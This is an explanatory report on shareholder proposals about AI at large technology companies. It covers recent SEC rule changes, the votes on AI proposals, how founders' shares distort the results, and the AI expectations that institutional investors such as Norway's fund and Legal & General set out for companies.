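Filers often prefer an agreement to a vote they expect to lose. The company promises to publish something or change a policy, and the filer withdraws the proposal. The two sides can still reach an agreement after the company has tried to exclude the proposal. According to the voting research firm Manifest, Apple asked to exclude a proposal from the conservative American Family Association about software that identifies child sexual abuse material, then reached an agreement with the group, which withdrew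 the proposal.

Filers withdrew 46 proposals across all American companies in the 2026 season, 7% of those submitted, down from 106 in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). These figures may be too low, since some filers and companies settle without telling anyone.

If the two sides do not settle and the company does not exclude the proposal, the company prints it with a board statement explaining why shareholders should vote against it. The board must show the filer this statement at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement. Both sides can then campaign. Until January 2026, even small filers could post their arguments on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. SEC staff now object to this unless the filer owns more than $5 million of the company's shares. Gibson Dunn found that such postings fell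 from 211 in 2025 to 64 in 2026.

Shareholders can file a losing proposal again if it got enough votes. For three years after a vote, a company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject if support was too low. The required support rises with the number of times shareholders have voted on the subject in the past five years. The SEC raised the thresholds from 3%, 6% and 10% to 5%, 15% and 25%, as it had proposed (SEC, 2019).

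The company counts founders' votes too, so the thresholds are much harder to reach at a dual-class company. The last column of the table assumes full turnout at Alphabet, with all Class B holders voting against the proposal.

| Times shareholders have voted on the subject | Support needed at the latest vote | Share of Alphabet's Class A votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5% | 12% |
| Twice | 15% | 36% |
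| Three times or more | 25% | 61% |

After a third vote, Alphabet could therefore keep a subject off its ballot even if 60% of Class A votes had supported it.

### ExxonMobil's lawsuit

In January 2024 the oil company ExxonMobil sued two shareholders in a federal court in Texas instead of going to the SEC's staff. Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm in Massachusetts, and Follow This, a Dutch campaign group, had asked Exxon to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. Exxon argued that the proposal concerned ordinary business and that too few shareholders had supported similar proposals before.

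The filers withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but Exxon continued the lawsuit because it expected them to try again. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This for lack of jurisdiction and let the claim against Arjuna go ahead. Arjuna then promised never to file another climate proposal at Exxon. The judge dismissed the case in June 2024 without deciding whether Exxon could have excluded the proposal.

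Arjuna has also filed proposals on AI-generated misinformation at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Its promise did not cover those, and no leading AI company is known to have sued a filer in the same way. But Exxon showed that a company could impose large legal bills on a small investor over a non-binding request, even after the investor withdrew it.

It is hard to say how many filers the lawsuit deterred. Exxon's 2025 ballot had no shareholder proposals. Across all companies, Gibson Dunn counted 87 proposals on emissions targets or climate transition plans in 2024 and only 28 in 2026. But during the same period, the SEC made it easier for companies to exclude proposals, and investors became less enthusiastic about climate proposals, so the lawsuit probably explains only part of the fall.

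### What changed in 2025 and 2026

When the SEC's staff ruled on Apple's request, their policy was to consider whether an issue mattered to society at large. In February 2025 they issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, under which they instead consider whether the issue is significant to the particular company. This test may be less of an obstacle at AI developers than elsewhere, since Alphabet, for example, could hardly argue that the safety of its AI is unimportant to its business.

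According to ISS-Corporate's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), the bulletin greatly increased the number of proposals that companies left out in 2025. Gibson Dunn's figures suggest that this was mostly because companies asked to exclude proposals more often. They made 378 requests, up from 269 the year before, and the staff granted about the same share of the requests it answered (69%, compared with 68%). The bulletin also can't explain the whole increase, because Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, found that 44 of the 2025 notices concerned one man, Chris Mueller, who repeatedly failed to show that he was eligible to file.

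In November 2025 the SEC staff stopped judging nearly all disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. If a company declared that it had a "reasonable basis" for excluding one, the staff would reply that they did not object, without considering whether the company was right. A filer who disagreed would have to negotiate or go to court.

Most companies did not exclude all shareholder proposals from their ballots, although some investors had expected them to. Gibson Dunn counted 166 exclusions among 640 proposals in 2026, compared with 201 among 802 in 2025. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) counted 174 among 726, compared with 192 among 864. In both counts, exclusions fell, but their share of proposals rose slightly, to about a quarter.

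Companies appear to have excluded at most one AI proposal in 2026. Gibson Dunn counted eleven AI proposals, six of which went to a vote. Companies tried to exclude two, but one company withdrew its request and the other received a no-objection letter. The count may omit proposals on privacy or human rights that also concern AI.

*The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026) explains that companies held back from excluding proposals because, without a staff ruling to rely on, they risked a lawsuit or a campaign against their directors. Many of the proposals were going to lose anyway, so it was simpler to let shareholders vote.

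Six filers sued companies over their proposals in 2026, compared with fewer than 30 such cases in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Three of the six companies settled, and New York State's pension fund won a court order putting its proposal on the ballot at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. Judges refused similar orders in the other two cases.

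Individual filers, who can rarely afford to sue, did worse. Gerber and Gim found that about 45% of excluded proposals came from one man, John Chevedden, who files dozens every year. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* reports that new and revised proposals were also excluded disproportionately often. A pension fund's repeat of a familiar proposal about AI and privacy is therefore fairly safe from exclusion, while a new proposal about loss of control over AI from someone with $2,000 of stock is much easier to exclude.

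SEC staff stopped sending even no-objection letters on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). A month later, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and company bylaws. No state requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

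Filers could still raise a proposal under a company's bylaws and send their own ballots to other shareholders, though this would be expensive. The investment firm Trillium threatened to do this in 2026 after BJ's excluded its climate proposal, and BJ's agreed to put the proposal back. But the SEC also wants to weaken this tactic. Under a second change, when shareholders return the company's ballot, managers could use those shareholders' votes against any proposal that is not on it, unless the shareholders tick a box to prevent this. Public comments closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before the 2027 annual meetings, according to McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*.

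A 2025 Texas law is an example of what a state might do with more freedom. It lets listed companies based in the state require a filer to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. It is unsettled whether a company can apply these terms to a proposal that meets the federal rule, but abolishing the rule would remove the conflict. SpaceX is a Texas company, and a filer there would have to ask Elon Musk for support to reach holders of 67% of the votes.

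### Is the rule worth keeping?

The SEC's main argument is legal. Its chairman, Atkins, wrote in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026) that Congress never gave the agency power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that the states should decide. Malinconico, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, added that abolishing the rule would stop its interpretation from swinging with each change of administration.

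Businesses also complain about the cost. The SEC estimates that abolition would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot cost it about $490,000, which is trivial for a company that makes more than $100 billion a year in profit but would matter more to a small one.

McRitchie, who files proposals himself, argues that each one takes up about a page in a document the company sends out anyway, and that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research in which share prices rose by 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That is weak evidence for the value of AI proposals, which seldom concern shareholders' voting rights and have not passed at the leading AI companies. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, makes the more relevant point that shareholders use the rule to get companies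 to talk to them.

Critics are right that many filings are repetitive. Chevedden and his associates filed 55 of the 59 proposals in 2026 about shareholders' right to call special meetings. But those that went to a vote averaged 40% support, so many other shareholders wanted them. Proposals from opponents of corporate climate and diversity policies averaged only 1%, and companies can already exclude a proposal the next time it is filed if it got less than 5%.

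The objection that shareholders should leave such matters to managers is more serious for AI, because most shareholders cannot tell whether a model is safe to release, and a company could not sensibly reveal everything they would need to know. That is a reason not to let shareholders decide on particular releases, which the current rule already prevents. They can still judge whether the board should have a committee responsible for a model's safety without understanding how the model works.

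If shareholder proposals were abolished, AI campaigners would lose little formal power at founder-controlled companies, but they would lose a cheap way to make a board defend itself in public and to find out how many other shareholders have the same concerns.

Filing a proposal is harder in Britain, but companies have fewer grounds to refuse one. A company must circulate a resolution at the request of shareholders with 5% of the votes, or of 100 shareholders who hold an average of at least £100 each of paid-up share capital. It can refuse only if the resolution would have no legal effect or is defamatory, frivolous or vexatious, with no exception for ordinary business. Campaigners generally use special resolutions, which need 75% of the vote but bind the company if they pass. Google DeepMind is a British company, but people worried about its models can't use these rules because Alphabet owns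 all of its shares.

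## What have AI proposals asked for, and how have the votes gone?

Most AI proposals ask a company to publish a report on some harm that its AI might do. None has passed at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, although one at Meta in 2024 won a majority of the independent vote, according to its filers. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which is a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote.

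### The main votes

The table covers the main AI proposals at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, with Apple, Netflix and Amazon for comparison. Each percentage is the votes in favour divided by the total votes for and against, excluding abstentions. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025) give its official counts, and Microsoft published its own for December 2025. Percentages marked "about" are less exact, and Meta's 2024 percentage is estimated from the filers' count of independent votes.

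| Meeting | Filer | Request | Kind of risk | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | AFL-CIO funds | Report on uses of AI and ethical guidelines | Jobs, bias, privacy | About 37% |
| Meta, 2024 | Open MIC, Arjuna Capital and Ekō | Annual report on generative AI and misinformation | Misinformation | About 17% |
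| Netflix, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on uses of AI and ethical guidelines | Jobs | About 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Open MIC, Arjuna Capital and Ekō | Annual report on generative AI and misinformation | Misinformation | 17.6% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on where AI training data comes from | Privacy, copyright | About 36% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of data used in AI | Privacy, copyright | 12.4% |
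| Microsoft, December 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of data used in AI | Privacy, copyright | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Religious and other investors | Report on checks against customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Military use, surveillance | 26.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Climate-minded investors | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's demand for electricity | Energy use | 18.4% |
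| Meta, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of data used in AI | Privacy, copyright | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of data used in AI | Privacy, copyright | 12.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of ways to reduce false information | Misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | SHARE | Oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | Human rights, general oversight | 3.7% |

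A proposal for Alphabet to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights got 18.6% of the vote in 2024 and 14.3% in 2025. In both years, this was the highest share for any AI proposal at the company.

The very lowest results are weak evidence of what shareholders think, because a filer can raise a proposal at the meeting itself, when nearly everybody has already voted. A 2025 proposal raised this way at Alphabet, which asked for a report on preloading AI apps onto Android phones, got 342 votes out of 12.5 billion. A 2026 proposal for a council to advise Amazon on AI and its workers got 0.001%, probably for the same reason.

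### Oversight at Alphabet

SHARE's 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to extend its audit committee's charter to cover AI, particularly where it might affect the human rights of users and other people. In the statement that Alphabet (2026) printed with the proposal, SHARE wrote that in October 2025 the company had deleted civil and human rights from the list of things the committee must oversee. SHARE also pointed out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had already made a board committee responsible for AI.

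Alphabet's board replied that all of its directors oversee AI and that broadly worded charters let committees adapt as risks change. It added that a Risk and Compliance Committee, which it set up in the same month as the deletion, covers AI "as needed". That committee met once in 2025, while the audit committee met thirteen times, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The new committee existed for only the last three months of the year, so a single meeting is not strong evidence of neglect. But "as needed" lets the committee decide that it has no work to do on AI. SHARE's wording would have removed that discretion, though it would not have given the committee any power to stop a model.

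SHARE's proposal got 3.7% of the vote, half what a similar proposal got in 2024. The earlier version would have made the audit committee responsible for AI and for ensuring that managers followed Google's AI principles, according to PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. Glass Lewis thinks shareholders hesitate to overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may worry about overloading audit committees. Shopify's board likewise called a responsible AI proposal a "solution in search of a problem", and shareholders voted it down (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

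### Military and police customers at Microsoft

Of the recent proposals at Microsoft that name AI, one about its customers won the most support. It asks the board to report on how well the company's checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war, according to the text published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic campaign group.

The filers' main example is Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, which stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's first review found no misuse, and its second found the data only after journalists had reported it, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The filers also cite a Chinese surveillance company linked to the repression of Uyghurs, and reports that American immigration officers rely increasingly on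 Microsoft's cloud. They complain that Microsoft's June 2026 summary of the second review did not explain the review's methods or address whether the army had used the data to choose targets.

Microsoft responded to the 2025 version partly by changing its procedures. A month before the vote, it told shareholders about a new portal called Trusted Technology Review and stronger human rights checks, according to Boardroom Alpha, a firm that tracks company filings. The first review failed, which is a good reason to want evidence that the checks now work. However, the proposal asks the board to publish that evidence itself, and the board could overlook a problem that the company has already missed once.

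The proposal got 26.3% of the vote in December 2025. A separate request for a report on Microsoft's data centres in countries with poor human rights records got 27.5%. Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, so these figures are a fair measure of what its shareholders wanted.

Microsoft shareholders will vote on the customer proposal again on 8 December 2026. The lead filer is the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic sisters, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers. The $300 million stake is only about 0.01% of the company, so the result depends on institutions that did not file.

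### Misinformation at Meta and Alphabet

Open MIC, a non-profit that campaigns on technology companies, filed the 2024 misinformation proposals jointly with Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō. The filers asked Meta and Alphabet for a yearly report on how generative AI, which produces text, images and video, might spread falsehoods. Each company would assess the danger to its business and the public, set out its planned response, and explain how it would measure whether that response worked. In Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), Jessica Dheere of the non-profit argued that investors "can't just take companies at their word".

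Vancity's 2026 proposal at Alphabet cited lawsuits in Delaware, Minnesota, Washington and Brazil over false statements by Google's AI. It also noted that Google had withdrawn its Gemma model from one of its services after a US senator said the model had invented criminal allegations about her. The proposal also cited NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information and had found that Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Vancity asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do.

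Alphabet's board listed what the company already does. Its testers ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad behaviour from its models, and its SynthID tool puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research also test some models. But the board gave no figure for how often Gemini still gets facts wrong, which was Vancity's main complaint. NewsGuard's figure comes from deliberately testing the model with false claims, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users are misled. An outside assessment could have provided a better figure.

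In 2026 investors asked Meta, Alphabet and Amazon how they would keep their promises on greenhouse gas emissions while AI used ever more electricity. Andrea Ranger of the investment firm Trillium said that companies racing to build AI risked undermining those promises just when long-term thinking mattered most, according to Insurance Journal (2026). All three boards opposed the request, saying they already published enough about the climate. Meta's board has used the same defence against proposals on other subjects.

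### Conservative and labour filers

In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center filed the AI proposal that won the most support from independent shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta. The center asked each company for a yearly report on the risk that it will use other people's data improperly to build its AI. At Alphabet, the center warned about personal information, copyrighted works and customers' business secrets, and listed Google's past privacy cases. Alphabet's board answered that the company keeps an auditable record of where its data comes from and lets website owners opt out of AI training.

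Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other large proxy adviser, backed this request at both companies in 2026. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that ISS opposed proposals at Alphabet from investors on the left on misinformation, oversight and privacy. One likely reason for its support is that a lawsuit over data can cost a company a great deal of money, so the request appeals to shareholders who care only about returns.

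Conservative filers get much less support when they ask about political bias. A 2025 proposal on discrimination by generative AI won 0.5% of the vote at Alphabet, and one on censorship won 0.7% at Microsoft. According to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*, the Alphabet filer argued that AI companies use rules against "misinformation" and "hate speech" to silence legitimate opinions, and cited the previous year's misinformation proposal as part of the problem. Within a year, shareholders had asked Alphabet both to do more about false statements by its AI and to be more wary of suppressing them.

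In 2026 the Center also asked Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle to keep accepting shareholder proposals whatever happens to the federal rule, and Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*.

Labour groups had their best year in 2024, when the AFL-CIO's requests did well at Apple and Netflix. Glass Lewis thinks filers singled out media companies because of the 2023 Hollywood strikes. Unions have been less successful at the companies that build the most advanced AI. In 2026 Amazon left a responsible AI proposal off its ballot, and SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible. Westcott reports that the campaign had little effect and that ISS supported the directors.

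### Nothing on catastrophic risk

No proposal on Alphabet's ballots from 2024 to 2026, Microsoft's 2025 ballot or Meta's 2026 ballot was about catastrophic harm from AI. Alphabet's shareholders did vote in 2024 on a proposal about the dangers of wireless radiation, which got 0.8%. Vancity's statement uses the words "existential threat" to describe a threat to generative AI as a business. A filer may have submitted a proposal on catastrophic risk and withdrawn it after private talks, in which case it would not appear on a ballot.

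The filers' backgrounds probably explain much of this. Most of them worked on human rights, privacy, labour or climate before AI became important, and brought those concerns to it. Filers also look for harms that have already cost a company money, because a lawsuit or a fine is easier to explain in a 500-word statement than an accident that hasn't happened. People who worry mainly about catastrophe have tended to put their money into research and policy.

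SHARE's result suggests that a proposal on catastrophic risk would struggle if it asked to change the board's committees. One that asked only for a report might do better, particularly if it focused on what an accident would cost shareholders. The Center's requests took this approach while also mentioning "public welfare". A filer on catastrophic risk could do the same and ask, for example, how the board would learn that a model had dangerous abilities and who would decide whether to release it. No vote so far shows how many shareholders would support such a proposal.

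### How founders' votes distort the result

At Alphabet and Meta the official percentages badly understate what outside shareholders think. Suppose insiders cast a fraction *f* of the votes and all oppose a proposal. If total support is *s*, then support among independent shareholders is

*s* / (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 60%, a proposal that gets 17% in total has 42.5% of the independent vote. No proposal can get more than 40% in total, even if every independent shareholder supports it.

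In the formula, *f* should be the insiders' share of the votes cast. This is larger than their share of all votes, because founders vote all their shares and many small investors don't vote. Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes at the time of its 2026 meeting, but figures in *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger Mr. CorpGov, imply that he cast about 69% of the votes on shareholder proposals. The 10.2% support for the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal therefore represents 32.9% of the independent vote. Using 60.8% for *f* would give only 26%.

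If all holders of Alphabet's Class B shares voted in June 2026, they cast about 68% of the votes. A proposal they all opposed could therefore get at most about 32%. The request for one vote per share got 31.1%, close to that maximum.

Estimates of independent support also depend on who counts as an insider. Open MIC calculated that its 2024 misinformation proposals won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. Its Alphabet figure implies that it removed about 7.8 billion votes belonging to the founders and a few other insiders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* removed every Class B vote, about 8.4 billion. Removing that many votes from the 2024 result would raise independent support to about 52%. It is therefore unclear whether most of Alphabet's outside shareholders supported the proposal, though close to half clearly did.

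The climate proposals are a useful check on the method, because investors made the same request at three companies in the same season. Outside shareholders at the three companies evidently had similar views. Without the founders' votes, support was about 22% at Meta and 23% at Alphabet, compared with official support of 18.4% at Amazon. Official support was only 6.9% at Meta and 7.4% at Alphabet because those figures include the founders' votes.

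They differed more over data. The Center's request won about 38% of independent votes at Alphabet and 33% at Meta in 2026, but only 13.4% at Microsoft six months earlier. Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising that relies on personal data, and both have paid large privacy settlements, so their shareholders had more reason to worry. ISS's endorsement probably helped too.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the Center's request will return in 2027. But the request got 12.3%, short of the 15% that the SEC's rule requires at the second vote, so Alphabet could leave it off the ballot even though more than a third of independent votes supported it. SHARE's proposal has the same problem, and Alphabet might argue that a request for board oversight of catastrophic risk was too similar to be allowed.

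### Why support has fallen

Filers have become more interested in AI while shareholder proposals in general have declined. In 2026 the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, according to Glass Lewis, whose count includes requests about data centres' energy and water use.

Part of the fall in average support comes from a change in what filers ask for. Alphabet's three AI proposals averaged 14.5% in 2024, and its three in 2025 averaged 9%. Most of that drop comes from the 2025 proposal on discrimination, which got 0.5%. The other two averaged 13.3%. In 2026 Inspire Investing, a conservative firm, asked Alphabet for a report on AI's use of water. That proposal got 1.5% and lowered the average again.

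But support also fell for requests that filers repeated. At Alphabet, the advertising proposal lost about a quarter of its support between 2024 and 2025, and the misinformation and oversight requests lost about half between 2024 and 2026. The wording changed somewhat, so these comparisons are not exact. The steepest fall was at Microsoft, where support for the Center's data request went from about 36% to 13.4% in one year. Neither a founder's votes nor a separate proposal on censorship can explain that drop.

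A likelier cause is that large institutions and their advisers turned against environmental and social proposals of every kind. ISS backed 55% of such proposals in 2024, excluding those from conservative groups, but only 13% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, according to Westcott. Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025) reports that average support for shareholder proposals at the hundred largest American companies fell by about a quarter, from 17.1% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2025. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta lost more than half their support, so the general retreat explains a good part of their decline but not all of it.

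It is hard to tell whether ISS led investors or followed them. The Center's request, which ISS backed in 2026, got almost exactly the same support as the year before at both Alphabet and Meta. The misinformation request, which ISS opposed, got far less support than in 2024. This is consistent with many funds following ISS's advice, but funds and ISS may have judged the proposals the same way independently. Both also faced political pressure from federal and state officials, who had attacked investors for considering social and environmental issues. As You Sow, a campaign group that files many proposals, told Westcott's readers that political polarisation and new SEC guidance had also moved filers from proposals to private talks.

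Some shareholders may have stopped supporting AI proposals because companies now publish more about AI, which is the explanation boards would prefer. But this probably doesn't account for the whole drop in support, which came in the year that ISS stopped supporting most social proposals. Alphabet, for example, publishes a yearly report on responsible AI and technical documents for each major model. But it has reported on how it applies its AI principles since 2019, and the misinformation proposal still got 17.6% in 2024.

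Shareholders may also be reluctant to criticise companies that are making them rich. But although Alphabet's profit rose by 32% in 2025, to $132 billion, its shareholders opposed the board on other matters in June 2026. Nearly all the independent votes went to the proposal for one vote per share, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that about three-fifths of them did not support executives' pay. These investors cared about their own rights and money, but fewer of them voted for a report on what AI might do to other people.

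According to Westcott, average support for environmental and social proposals across all companies stopped falling in 2026 and settled at about 10%. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, however, kept falling. Microsoft's vote on 8 December should show more clearly whether shareholders are still losing interest, because the proposal repeats a request that got 26.3% support a year earlier and the company has no controlling founder.

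## What do large institutional investors ask of AI companies?

Large institutional investors mostly ask AI companies to make the board responsible for AI, publish their policies, check their systems for harm and respect human rights. The best-known sets of expectations do not cover how a company would prevent a catastrophe. Several European funds have published detailed requests and pursue them in private meetings. The three American managers with the most votes had published no such expectations by February 2026, and they have opposed almost every AI proposal.

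### What stewardship codes require

A stewardship code describes how investors should use their rights as owners, so it applies to funds rather than to the companies they invest in. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (Financial Reporting Council, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and has no requirements on AI. Its nearly 300 signatories manage about £50 trillion, according to The Accountant. They publish yearly reports on how they applied the code's principles, but they choose which subjects to raise with companies, so a fund could comply in full without mentioning AI.

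If a fund decides that AI is a danger to the whole market, Principle 2 of the code becomes relevant. Under that principle, signatories should identify and respond to risks that they cannot avoid by diversifying, such as an AI accident that damaged the whole economy. Under Principle 3, they should explain the purpose of their engagements, their progress and why they escalated any of them.

The previous code, from 2020, defined stewardship as leading to "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The Financial Reporting Council dropped those words from the new definition, which mentions only value for clients and beneficiaries. Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition* reports that some people in the industry regard the change as a lowering of standards. Under the new code's introduction, investors are still expected to have regard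 to society, but the new definition makes it slightly easier for a fund to justify ignoring harm to people other than its clients and beneficiaries.

The International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), a membership body for institutional investors, also has general stewardship principles. According to PRI, the draft of their latest revision has five chapters, on subjects such as voting and public policy, and none is devoted to AI. ICGN covers AI in a separate guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, by its staff members Neervoort and Rang (2024). The guide lists ten questions that investors may choose to put to a board, including who would be held responsible for an AI controversy and whether the board has discussed how the company's systems were tested.

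ICGN's guide lists risks including bias, false information, copyright infringement and stolen data. The only listed risk that directly threatens lives is the malfunction of an autonomous machine. ICGN took much of its framework from Norway's sovereign wealth fund, so the agreement between their two documents is not evidence that investors reached the same view independently.

### What three investors expect

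Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's wealth fund, the world's largest single investor in shares. *Responsible artificial intelligence* (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, August 2023) sets out the fund's position. The fund sent its views on AI to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). Legal & General, a British insurer and asset manager, published its expectations in October 2023. EOS at Federated Hermes, which other investors pay to talk to companies on their behalf, published its much longer *Governance Principles* in 2025.

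| | Norges Bank Investment Management | Legal & General | EOS at Federated Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | The whole board is accountable and needs expertise in proportion to the risk | A named director or committee, and training at least once a year | Directors with a strong understanding of the technology; an ethics committee chaired by a director may help |
| Disclosure | How the company designed, trained and tested its systems | Policies, risk processes and when customers are dealing with AI | Ethical principles, examples of uses, and lobbying on AI rules |
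| Testing | Study of a system's limits and the consequences of failure, with independent checks and regular audits | Safety assessments throughout a product's life; outside assessment is something to consider for high-risk systems | Impact assessments and independent audits |
| Human rights | Policies that follow international standards | Human rights as part of safety assessments | Policies that follow United Nations principles, with attention to privacy, free expression and children |
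| Severe harm | Additional controls | A list of high-risk systems and plans to reduce the risk | "No-go areas" that the company will not enter |

Investors disagree about how much a board needs to know about AI. An official of the Norwegian fund said that a board does not need an AI expert but should understand, as a group, how the company uses AI and whether it does so responsibly. EOS wants individual directors who can challenge managers on the technology. It also suggests tying part of executives' pay to digital governance targets.

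Independent testing is probably the most useful thing investors request from companies that build the most advanced models. Norges Bank Investment Management firmly asks for it, while Legal & General asks only that companies with high-risk systems consider it. But neither specifies which abilities the testers should look for or what a company should do if a model fails. Alphabet already lets outside evaluators test some of its models, so it could say it meets the request.

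None of the three names loss of control or weapons capable of mass casualties among its main expectations. Norges Bank Investment Management comes closest, asking for additional controls on AI that could pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes" and for humans to keep effective control. EOS mentions artificial general intelligence as a reason to set up good governance early, but its examples of no-go areas are tools that trick people into thinking they are talking to a human and, possibly, live facial recognition in public places. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* also concentrates on environmental and ethical effects.

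An investor worried about catastrophe could still use these documents. EOS's cybersecurity section recommends that companies plan for unlikely scenarios "with extreme consequences", and an investor could easily extend that recommendation to a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. The investor could also ask whether releasing such a model is one of the company's no-go areas. But a company can meet the written expectations without having a good answer to such questions.

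The same investors also want companies to use more AI. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) reports that Nicolai Tangen, who runs the Norwegian fund, said companies that did not engage with AI would show themselves to be "complete morons". Wanting a company to use AI both widely and carefully is consistent, but an executive who hears both requests may reasonably conclude that falling behind would annoy the fund more than publishing a thin safety report.

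Investors' worries may have grown since then. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for PRI, report that two-thirds of respondents to a poll at its twentieth anniversary event in London thought the potential downside of AI over the next five years was at least as great as that of climate change. Attendees at such an event are more interested in social risks than most fund managers, so the poll is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams also write that investors were largely absent from the stage when governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations dialogue on governing AI.

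### When a fund would vote against a director

A few pension funds address AI in their voting policies. San Francisco's fund generally considers AI oversight only if poor oversight has already caused material harm to shareholders, according to the policy reprinted by Majority Action. Vermont's fund also waits for harm to shareholders. Railpen, the British railway workers' fund, would consider voting against a director after "egregious social impact" if the company's governance was also inadequate.

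Railpen describes itself as a universal owner with a duty to act on risks to the economy for decades ahead, but its voting policy still depends on evidence that something has already gone badly wrong. Waiting for harm makes sense for a privacy breach, because the company and its next board can learn from it, but much less sense for an accident that could kill many people.

Florida's $257 billion State Board of Administration has a better rule for this purpose because it can be used before an accident happens. According to Responsible Investor, the fund may oppose the directors responsible for AI if they have failed to set risk guidelines, review managers' proposals and build expertise. Majority Action reported in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in its voting policy, but it seems to have overlooked Florida's.

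### How private engagement works

An investor starts by choosing an issue and deciding what it wants the company to change. "Publish the results of outside tests before each major release" is a better objective than "improve AI safety" because it is easy to check whether the company has met it. The investor then writes to the company and asks for a meeting. The first reply usually comes from the investor relations department, which may arrange a conversation with specialists, executives or a director, or may block the investor from meeting them.

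Investors track companies' progress against milestones. EOS uses four: it has raised the concern with the company, the company has accepted that the issue matters, the company has a credible plan, and the company has carried it out. If progress stops, the investor can write to the chair, work with other shareholders, criticise the company publicly, file a proposal or vote against a director. Announcing a vote in advance applies pressure with fairly little effort. Norges Bank Investment Management does so routinely, and Legal & General does so for contentious or high-profile votes, according to *Stewardship in AQTION*.

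Legal & General counted 4,399 engagements in 2024, of which 3,720 were written and only 679 were meetings or calls. Climate change came up in 3,174 of the 4,399. AI was not among the four most common topics, although Legal & General engaged that year with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft over the AI they were building.

A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies saves money by raising one topic with many of them instead of studying each business. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that investors may choose a topic to please their clients, or take it up without enough expertise to help. This is particularly likely with AI because few stewardship teams have the technical knowledge to judge whether a company tested a model properly, while anyone can ask whether it has published a set of principles.

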